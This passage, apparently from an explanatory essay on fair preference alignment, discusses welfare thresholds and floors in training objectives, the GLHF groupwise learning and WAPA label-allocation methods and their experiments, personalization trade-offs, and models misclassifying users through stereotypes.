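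Timmer's other replies are better. A distinction can be real even if its boundary is blurred, as with day and night. Some requirements can also be met completely, so someone who is already free from deprivation gains nothing relevant by becoming "very free from deprivation." And a society may need to set a threshold without believing that it exists in nature. On this view, which Timmer calls political sufficientarianism, a threshold chosen by a fair procedure can be legitimate even if a slightly different one would have done just as well.

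One can go further, because in some circumstances a threshold is unavoidable. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, start with any procedure that looks at everyone's situation and gives each person a pass or a fail. Suppose it has three properties:

- improving people's situations never turns a pass into a fail;
- a person's grade depends only on their own situation, not on anyone else's;
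- if people swap situations, they swap grades.

None of these properties is stated in terms of a threshold. But Basili and colleagues prove that the procedure has them exactly when it applies a threshold, provided that there are finitely many possible situations and the procedure neither always passes everyone nor always fails everyone.

The proof is simple when a single number describes each situation. The second property means your grade depends only on your own level, and the third means everyone at the same level gets the same grade. The first means that if one level passes, every higher level passes too, so the lowest passing level is the threshold.

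When there are several measures, more than one combination of minimum scores can count as enough. Suppose a company scores its model in each language from 1 to 5 for usefulness and for safety. It might accept a language that scores at least 4 for usefulness and 3 for safety, or at least 3 for usefulness and 5 for safety. Basili and colleagues call such a set of minimum combinations a threshold system.

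So a company that approves languages one at a time, consistently and without comparing them, already has a threshold, even if nobody has written it down. An outsider who saw enough of its decisions could work out the threshold. The theorem weakens the complaint that thresholds are an odd addition to one's ethics, though it doesn't show that the company's threshold is in a sensible place.

Basili and colleagues also argue that grading and repairing are separate tasks. A developer who finds that B doesn't have enough knows that something is wrong, and could then use almost any distributive rule to decide how to respond. Besides headcount and total shortfall, they analyse a rule that reduces the largest shortfall first, then the next largest. With a threshold of 0.8, this rule sets the dial to 0.5, where both groups are 0.05 short.

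Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and Basili and colleagues prove that suitable voting procedures exist, including simple majority voting with an odd number of voters. These procedures give voters no reason to lie, provided that each voter always prefers a threshold closer to the one they think is right. When the threshold is a single number, majority voting selects the median. If five people propose 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the result is 0.5, and the last person gains nothing by asking for 1.0 instead. If the proposals were averaged, asking for 1.0 would raise the result from 0.54 to 0.56. But majority voting doesn't protect B if most of the voters belong to A and want a low threshold because a high one would leave them worse off.

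### Training with a floor

In a training objective, the threshold becomes a floor, meaning a minimum welfare level f for each group:

maximize average welfare, subject to u_g ≥ f_g for every group g.

Standard training methods can't follow a constraint directly, so a developer can give each floor a multiplier, m_g, which starts at zero. Training then follows the gradient

Σ (μ_g + m_g) × ∇u_g,

which is the utilitarian gradient with m_g added to each group's share of users, μ_g. The multiplier is simply extra weight for the group. After each round, the developer updates it:

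new m_g = max(0, m_g + η(f_g − u_g)),

with η as the step size. The multiplier grows while the group is below its floor and shrinks while the group is above it.

Suppose B has a floor of 0.5, η is 0.5, and the dial settles fully after each update. B starts 0.31 below its floor, so its multiplier rises to 0.155 and the dial moves from 0.10 to 0.22. B is then 0.11 below its floor, so the multiplier rises to 0.21 and the dial moves to 0.26. The steps get smaller until the dial reaches 0.29 with a multiplier of 0.27. Each member of B then counts 3.7 times as much as each member of A, the same ratio as before.

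B keeps the extra weight as long as it needs it to stay at the floor, since without it the dial would return to 0.1. If better data later raised B's welfare by 0.35 at every setting, B's welfare would be 0.54 even with the dial at 0.1. The multiplier would then fall to zero, and the developer would again maximize the plain average. Under the prioritarian power function, however, B would keep some extra weight as long as it was worse off than A.

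Multipliers are never negative, so making a group worse off can't raise the score unless someone else gains. This is the main practical advantage of a floor over parity. It explains why minimum rates helped women as much as parity did in the census experiment by Mittelstadt and colleagues, without taking anything from men.

The earlier example of uncertain decisions shows why accuracy was also higher. Parity changed 10 decisions in each group and reduced accuracy by 110 units. A minimum rate set at the level the disadvantaged group reached under parity requires only that group's 10 changes, which reduce accuracy by 55 units. The other 55 units were lost through changes that only made the advantaged group worse off. Raising the disadvantaged group to the other group's original rate would require changing all 20 decisions in the disadvantaged group. That would reduce accuracy by 210 units,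 more than parity did.

Developers can easily adapt minimum rates to language models by setting minimum scores, though they need to measure those scores on examples held out from training. *Projection Optimization* takes a related approach, using target sets to steer several rewards towards a region of acceptable combinations. The next section covers a theorem on when group weights alone are enough to meet a set of feasible minimum scores.

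Floors that can't all be met need more thought. If both groups have a floor of 0.8, both multipliers keep growing and the dial drifts to 0.5, where the two groups are equally far short. The developer might have preferred to minimize the total shortfall, but the algorithm equalizes the two shortfalls by default.

The developer can instead minimize the total shortfall by capping each multiplier in proportion to the group's size. In this example, a cap of seven times a group's share of users is enough to bring the dial to 0.45. Caps also limit how much can be sacrificed to meet any floor, so they turn an absolute rule into a weighted one. A multiplier that stays at its cap is a sign that the floor is impossible to meet or requires a larger sacrifice than the developer had decided to accept.

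### Three candidate floors

A cautious developer might promise that training won't leave any group worse off than the starting model did. Another option is a harm limit, a common minimum below which the service is bad enough to hurt people. A developer could also guarantee each group some share of the welfare it would get from the best model the developer could build for it. Here is how the three groups invented earlier would fare, with a harm limit of 0.50 and a guaranteed share of 80%:

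| Group | Trained model | Starting level | Harm limit | 80% of own best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of a low-resource language | 0.45 | 0.20, met | 0.50, missed | 0.40, met |
| People who want short answers | 0.60 | 0.30, met | 0.50, met | 0.76, missed |
| Fiction writers | 0.72 | 0.70, met | 0.50, met | 0.64, met |

The trained model passes the first test completely, while the other two tests pick out different groups as short of enough.

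The easiest floor to measure is how well the starting model serves each group. This floor would catch real damage, such as the losses in low-resource languages that researchers have found after assistant training. But it is a poor standard of fairness, because every move of the dial hurts some group, so the floor keeps the dial wherever it started. Real starting models usually leave room for every group to gain, so the floor is more useful for catching regressions than for defining what is enough.

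A harm limit comes closest to what sufficientarians mean by a threshold, because it marks a change in what the service does to people. For example, a model might confuse two medicines if its comprehension falls below a certain level. But as Knight notes, people don't have to be sufficientarians to recognize such a threshold. If people need 100 pills to be free of severe pain and further pills do nothing, a utilitarian will also care a great deal about the hundredth pill. So a developer can adopt a harm limit without settling the philosophical dispute, as long as the limit corresponds to real harm.

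A model can meet a limit on harm without being useful, for example by refusing every medical question in Fijian so that it makes no dangerous errors. The developer therefore also needs to set a minimum level of usefulness, which gives something like the combinations of scores in a threshold system.

The harm limit is also the only one of these floors that fits the theorem about pass-or-fail grading when grades depend on welfare levels. The others can pass one group and fail another at the same level. At 0.65, fiction writers would meet the 80% standard and people who want short answers wouldn't. A defender would say that each group should be graded on the share of its own best level that it reaches, so every group does face the same standard. That is reasonable for style, but for languages it has the same weakness as measuring shortfalls, because a developer could lower its obligation by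 collecting less text.

A developer can only estimate whether a small group has reached the chosen floor. Timmer suggests treating unclear cases as below the threshold. If ten labellers represent a group and the standard error is about 0.09, the group would have to score around 0.65 before the developer could be 95% confident that its true average was above 0.5. On the dial, bringing B to 0.65 would lower each A member's score by another 0.08. Asking 90 more members of B would probably be less of a burden, and would shrink the safety margin from 0.15 to 0.05.

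## When different groups can be given different answers

Every trade-off on the dial depends on everyone getting the same setting. If the developer knows which group each user belongs to, it can set the dial to 0 for group A and to 1 for group B. Both groups then have a welfare of 1, and no shared setting is better by any standard covered so far.

Brodkey and colleagues give an even simpler case, with two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type has a different favourite, which gives it a welfare of 1, and gets 0 from the other answer. Any fixed mix of the two answers has an average welfare of 0.5, because raising one type's chance of getting its favourite lowers the other type's chance by the same amount. A model that knows each user's type can give everyone their favourite, which doubles the average to 1 and removes the trade-off between the types.

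Chatbots already have some of the information they need to personalize answers, from custom instructions, settings and memories of past conversations. A developer can add a user's preferences to the prompt, or train a small add-on for each user instead of a whole model. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) calls personalization a "genuine Pareto improvement". It is one on the dial, where each member of A gains 0.01 and each member of B gains 0.81 compared with the utilitarian setting. In practice, the improvement depends on whether the developer can learn what each group wants and tell who is in it.

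### Learning a mix of answers for each group

If groups don't overlap, a developer can train on each group's comparisons separately. But a user may belong to several groups, such as people over 45, people who work from home and parents, and can get only one answer. Training separately on every combination of traits would leave too little data for each.

Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), instead keeps one mix of answers and one weight for each group. For a given question, it works like this:

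1. When a user arrives, blend the mixes of all the groups they belong to, using the groups' weights.
2. Ask the user to compare two answers.
3. In the mix of every group the user belongs to, make the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely.
4. Give more weight to groups whose own mix would have done better than the blend, and less to those whose mix would have done worse.

The final model averages the blends from all the rounds. For example, if the blend for people over 45 gives an answer 60% of the time, the blend for people who work from home gives it 20% of the time, and the two have equal weight, someone in both groups gets that answer 40% of the time.

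The benchmark for each group is its own best fixed mix of answers. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no fixed mix would beat GLHF by more than a small margin in any of the groups. The margin is the chance that a group member prefers the fixed mix's answer minus the chance that they prefer GLHF's. It shrinks roughly in proportion to

1/√(T × p),

where T is the number of comparisons and p is the group's share of users. A group with 1% of users therefore has about ten times the margin of the population as a whole. Adding more groups costs little in itself, because the margin depends only on the logarithm of their number.

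The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. With four answers, six groups and about 3,000 comparisons, the formula gives a margin of 0.85 for the whole population at 95% confidence. For a group with 14% of the users, it gives 2.6, which guarantees nothing because a margin can't exceed 1. Reducing that margin to 0.1 would take roughly 190,000 comparisons from members of the group, all about the same question. Worst-case formulas like this are usually very pessimistic, so the experiments are better evidence of how well GLHF works.

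Even unlimited data doesn't guarantee each group its best achievable welfare. The limit on each group's distortion is the same as the best limit for a whole population, about 2.5 when k = 5. But if nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer, and the limit on drift allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. This is a reason to group people by what they want rather than by age or gender.

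A group's benchmark can also be too easy to meet. If half of a group wants long answers and half wants short ones, the best fixed mix of the two scores only 0.5 on average for the group. A model that always gives long answers meets that benchmark, even though half the group never gets the length it wants.

Overlapping groups can hide neglect too. Suppose there are three equally common kinds of users, all of whom want the same answer. One group contains kinds 1 and 2, and another contains kinds 2 and 3. If a model gives the right answer only to kind 2, those users raise both groups' averages to 0.5, so each group has a distortion of 2. But two-thirds of users get nothing, and the distortion for the whole population is 3. A developer can partly guard against this by including the whole population as one of the groups.

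### The coffee test

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used six overlapping groups: everyone, people over 45, women, people who knew less about coffee, parents, and people who worked from home. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison based on their ratings, and the researchers measured welfare using the ratings of people held out of the training data.

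The main comparison was with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for one mix of answers that no other mix would beat among the population as a whole. These are the average distortions of whichever group did worst:

| Method | Coffee ratings | Answers to "Why is the sky blue?" |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
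| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Under NLHF, the worst-served group could have had 28% more welfare from its own best mix of coffees, compared with 8% more under GLHF. Most of the improvement came from using the groups, since GLHF without them did little better than NLHF. Training without groups also left the worst-served group further from its best than serving the four coffees at random, because it shifted the mix towards what most people liked, which several of the groups didn't.

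GLHF also did slightly better than NLHF for the population as a whole, so the gain for the worst-served group didn't lower the average. When the researchers let the methods move further from the random mix, the worst-served group's distortion fell under GLHF and rose under the methods that ignored groups.

Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer. The second test was closer to a chatbot's work, but it had only six answers to one question, and its ratings came from Claude Haiku 4.5 playing 16 invented people. Brodkey and colleagues also chose some groups because their tastes differed from the majority's, which favours a method that uses groups. They didn't compare GLHF with other methods that use groups.

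### Why this isn't maximin

Under maximin, the worst-off group is the one with the lowest welfare, while GLHF's benchmark measures each group's shortfall as a ratio. By that measure, the people who want short answers are the worst served of the three invented groups from earlier, with a distortion of 1.58 compared with 1.11 for each of the other two.

Brodkey and colleagues point out that training on the worst group's loss can also ignore a group whose loss is below the maximum, even if that group is far from its own best. GLHF's guarantee, by contrast, covers all the groups at once.

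If each of the three groups can have its own model behaviour, they can all reach their best levels of 0.50, 0.95 and 0.80. Everyone gains, but the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups grows from 0.27 to 0.45. If the groups are equally large, the average rises by 0.16, so an egalitarian would prefer the shared model only if they weight the gap by a λ above about 0.89.

Speakers of the low-resource language are still at 0.50, and raising that ceiling requires better data in their language. The money for that data could be spent on another group instead, so personalization moves part of the trade-off from how the model behaves to how the developer spends its budget.

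### Dividing a budget of human labels

Human labels are one such cost. An AI model can predict each person's preferences instead, but its predictions are worse for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), a method for allocating a fixed number of human labels when AI labels fill in the rest.

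WAPA gives each person a score U, which is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that stand for their preferences. A human label counts as having no error. The method then chooses which comparisons to send to people so as to

maximize Σ w × g(U + 0.5),

where w is a person's fixed weight and g is the prioritarian power function. The value of one more label is therefore roughly

w × (U + 0.5)^(−γ) × (expected reduction in error).

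The curve favours people whose preferences the labels represent badly, and its effect fades as their labels improve. With the fixed weight, the developer chooses a group in advance and favours it however well the labels already represent it. For example, the maker of a tutoring app might give extra weight to students who prefer guiding questions to quick answers.

The developer must estimate the error before it sees the human label, so WAPA compares the AI model's prediction with the average prediction of several other models. Suppose the AI model gives a 90% chance that a person prefers answer 1. If the other models say 30% on average, the expected squared error is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57. If they also say 90%, the expected error is 0.09, so a human label is worth much more in the first case. WAPA repeatedly picks the most valuable comparison and updates that person's score. Ding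 and colleagues prove that this procedure maximizes the objective exactly, as long as the estimates stay fixed.

### Weights, floors and maximin

Their theorem about floors applies to groups that don't overlap. If the budget is large enough to meet every group's floor, then some set of fixed group weights always has a best allocation that meets every floor, even with γ = 0. Without those weights, maximizing the average can miss a floor that the developer could have met.

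Suppose two people have scores of 0.4 and 0.2, and a developer has one label, which would raise either person's score to 1. The developer has promised each person a minimum score, or floor, of 1 for the person at 0.4 and 0.2 for the other. Giving the label to the person at 0.2 yields a higher average, 0.7 instead of 0.6, but breaks the promise. The developer can keep the promise by giving the person at 0.4 more than 4/3 times the other's weight in the average. This leaves the worst-off person at 0.2, because floors protect whomever the developer chooses, who may not be the worst-off.

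The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but they depend on the data and the floors, so a developer still has to find them. Two allocations can also tie for best when only one meets the floors. The experiments used one extra weight for one designated group, which may not be enough to meet several floors.

Another theorem shows that if exactly one allocation gives the worst-represented person the highest possible score, WAPA's objective selects it once γ is high enough, whatever the fixed weights are. The γ that the proof requires can be far above the values used in the experiments, which were 0 and 6. For example, with 100 equally weighted people, a best possible minimum score of 0.80 and a next-best minimum of 0.79, the proof requires a γ of about 600.

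### Who gained and who lost

Ding and colleagues used collections of invented people from different world regions, and opinion survey answers from 3,130 real Americans. They designated a random tenth of the people in each collection and used human labels for 20% of the comparisons. In the invented collections, a language model also wrote the "human" preferences. The table shows the average accuracy score of the resulting labels, multiplied by 100, before any training. "Both priorities" means double weight for the designated group and γ = 6.

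| Labels | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Designated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Invented people, Africa* | | | |
| AI only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20% human, chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| 20% human, WAPA, plain average | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20% human, WAPA, both priorities | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| *Survey respondents, western US* | | | |
| AI only | 44.2 | 24.2 | 44.2 |
| 20% human, chosen at random | 55.4 | 35.5 | 55.7 |
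| 20% human, WAPA, plain average | 59.9 | 38.9 | 59.6 |
| 20% human, WAPA, both priorities | 59.5 | 42.1 | 68.4 |

Choosing the comparisons well helped everybody much more than either priority did. Adding both priorities then raised the designated group by about 4 points in the four main invented collections, while the average person lost at most 0.2 points. The worst-represented tenth lost slightly in three of those four collections. In the surveys, that tenth gained 0.9 to 3.3 points across all four regions.

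The likely reason is that the same γ gave much stronger priority to the worst-represented people in the surveys. In the African collection, the worst-represented tenth began at 0.77 and the average was 0.82. After adding 0.5 to both, γ = 6 gives a person at the lower level only about 1.25 times the weight of one at the average. In the western US, the levels were 0.24 and 0.44, so the same calculation gives about 4.2 times the weight. The double weight for the designated group was therefore the stronger of the two priorities in the African collection.

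The researchers also varied the priorities separately in the invented collections. Double weight alone raised the designated group by 9 to 10 points, but it used over a third of the labels on a tenth of the people and left everyone else worse off. The curve alone raised the worst-represented tenth by less than 0.3 points. When combined with double weight, the curve restored 1.2 to 1.5 points to that tenth but left the designated group worse off.

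Designating the people who start out worst represented doesn't solve the problem either. When Ding and colleagues tried this, the designated people gained more than 3 points, but the bottom tenth at the end did slightly worse than the bottom tenth under the plain average. Other people had taken the designated group's place at the bottom. A developer who wants to help the worst-off therefore has to keep checking who they are.

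### What remained after training

To test whether better labels lead to a better model, Ding and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the mixed labels and measured how well it predicted preferences on new questions. With both priorities, WAPA closed 75–86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on entirely correct labels. The strongest rival method closed 50–59% with the same number of human labels.

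The gap between AI labels and correct labels was small. For the African collection, the scores were 83.4 with AI labels, 84.8 with WAPA and 85.0 with correct labels. When the researchers repeated the test on two collections with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, WAPA closed only 28–33% of the gap. It raised scores by more than before, around 2 points, but correct labels would have added about 6. The percentage therefore depends a lot on how much correct labels could improve the score.

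The choice of priorities hardly mattered after training. Across four combinations in two collections, no group's score on the familiar people varied by more than 0.13 points. Without the curve, doubling the designated group's weight lowered that group's score by 0.1. The model was probably learning from one person's labels how to predict other people's preferences, which would spread the benefit across groups. That should happen less between groups with little in common, such as speakers of unrelated languages, but these experiments did not test this.

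### Rules and outputs that people share

Some behaviour has to be the same for everyone. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) suggests that a user might be allowed a rude or sarcastic assistant but not a racist or extremist one, which could harm other people. Gârbacea likewise wants universal safety rules around personalisation. But people disagree about what those rules should be, so the developer still needs a way to combine their views.

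A model may also need the same rule for every group because it can't check what users tell it. Nurses might want exact information about dangerous doses, while other users would be safer without it. If the model gives this information to anyone who claims to be a nurse, other users can get it by lying.

Other outputs affect people outside the conversation. Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A chatbot can give each resident a different answer, but the city can adopt only one policy, so a model that helps draft it faces the original trade-off. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that personalized content can create echo chambers and fragment public debate, which affects even people who never use the product.

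The dial can represent such effects. Suppose each group has its own setting, but what the model writes for A also reaches B and lowers the welfare of each member of B by 0.5(1 − x)², where x is A's setting. If both groups get exactly the answers they want, A has a welfare of 1 and B has 0.5. A utilitarian would move A's setting to 0.05, which gives B 0.55. Under maximin, the setting would be 0.41, which gives both groups 0.83. So the groups' interests can conflict even when each gets its own answers.

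### When the model has to guess

A developer who doesn't know the groups may try to find them in its data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous comparisons don't even reveal the average reward when people's tastes differ. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement comes from lasting differences between people or from forcing them to choose when they have no clear preference. Personalization can help a lot in the first case but does nothing for people who are indifferent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes research that recommends collecting richer feedback, such as a third response option in each comparison.

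Even when the groups are well defined, it may be unclear which one a user belongs to. Suppose the model classifies users from their conversations, correctly flagging 80% of group B as B but wrongly flagging 10% of group A. The utilitarian setting for any set of users equals B's share of that set, so it is 47% for flagged users and 2% for the rest.

| Users | Share of all users | Dial | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
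| A, not flagged | 81% | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| A, flagged | 9% | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| B, flagged | 8% | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| B, not flagged | 2% | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The overall average rises from 0.91 to 0.94, and B's average rises from 0.19 to 0.59. But this isn't a Pareto improvement, because the model's mistakes leave some people worse off than a shared setting would. The members of B whom the model fails to identify fall from 0.19 to 0.05.

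Applying maximin to individuals would set the dial to 0.5 for everyone, whatever the guesses, because both sets of users contain members of both groups. Applying it to group averages would make use of the guesses and bring each group's average to about 0.87, but the members of A whom the model wrongly flags would have only 0.17.

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used 14,000 simulated conversations to test what three small open models inferred about users from their food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. The models relied on stereotypes, especially about gender and race. All three sometimes inferred a gender that contradicted what the user had said, for instance when a man talked about designing clothes. People who don't fit their group's stereotype are therefore the most likely to be misclassified and given answers meant for another group.

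A wrong guess about a user's identity can affect the substance of an answer as well as its style. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models gave longer and more detailed answers to users they inferred to be men. The researchers could correct many of the wrong inferences by shifting the models' internal representations towards the user's stated identity, but this works only if the user has stated one.

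Letting users choose their own settings avoids guessing, though *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* notes that personalization may mainly benefit people who are good with technology. Suppose half of group B finds the setting for short answers and gets a welfare of 1. The other half then makes up only about 5% of the users still on the default. If the developer recalculates the utilitarian default for those users, the dial moves from 0.10 to 0.05, and the welfare of the B members who didn't find the setting falls from 0.19 to 0.10. Leaving the default at 0.10 would prevent this, and each member of A would be less than 0.01 worse off than with a default of 0.05.
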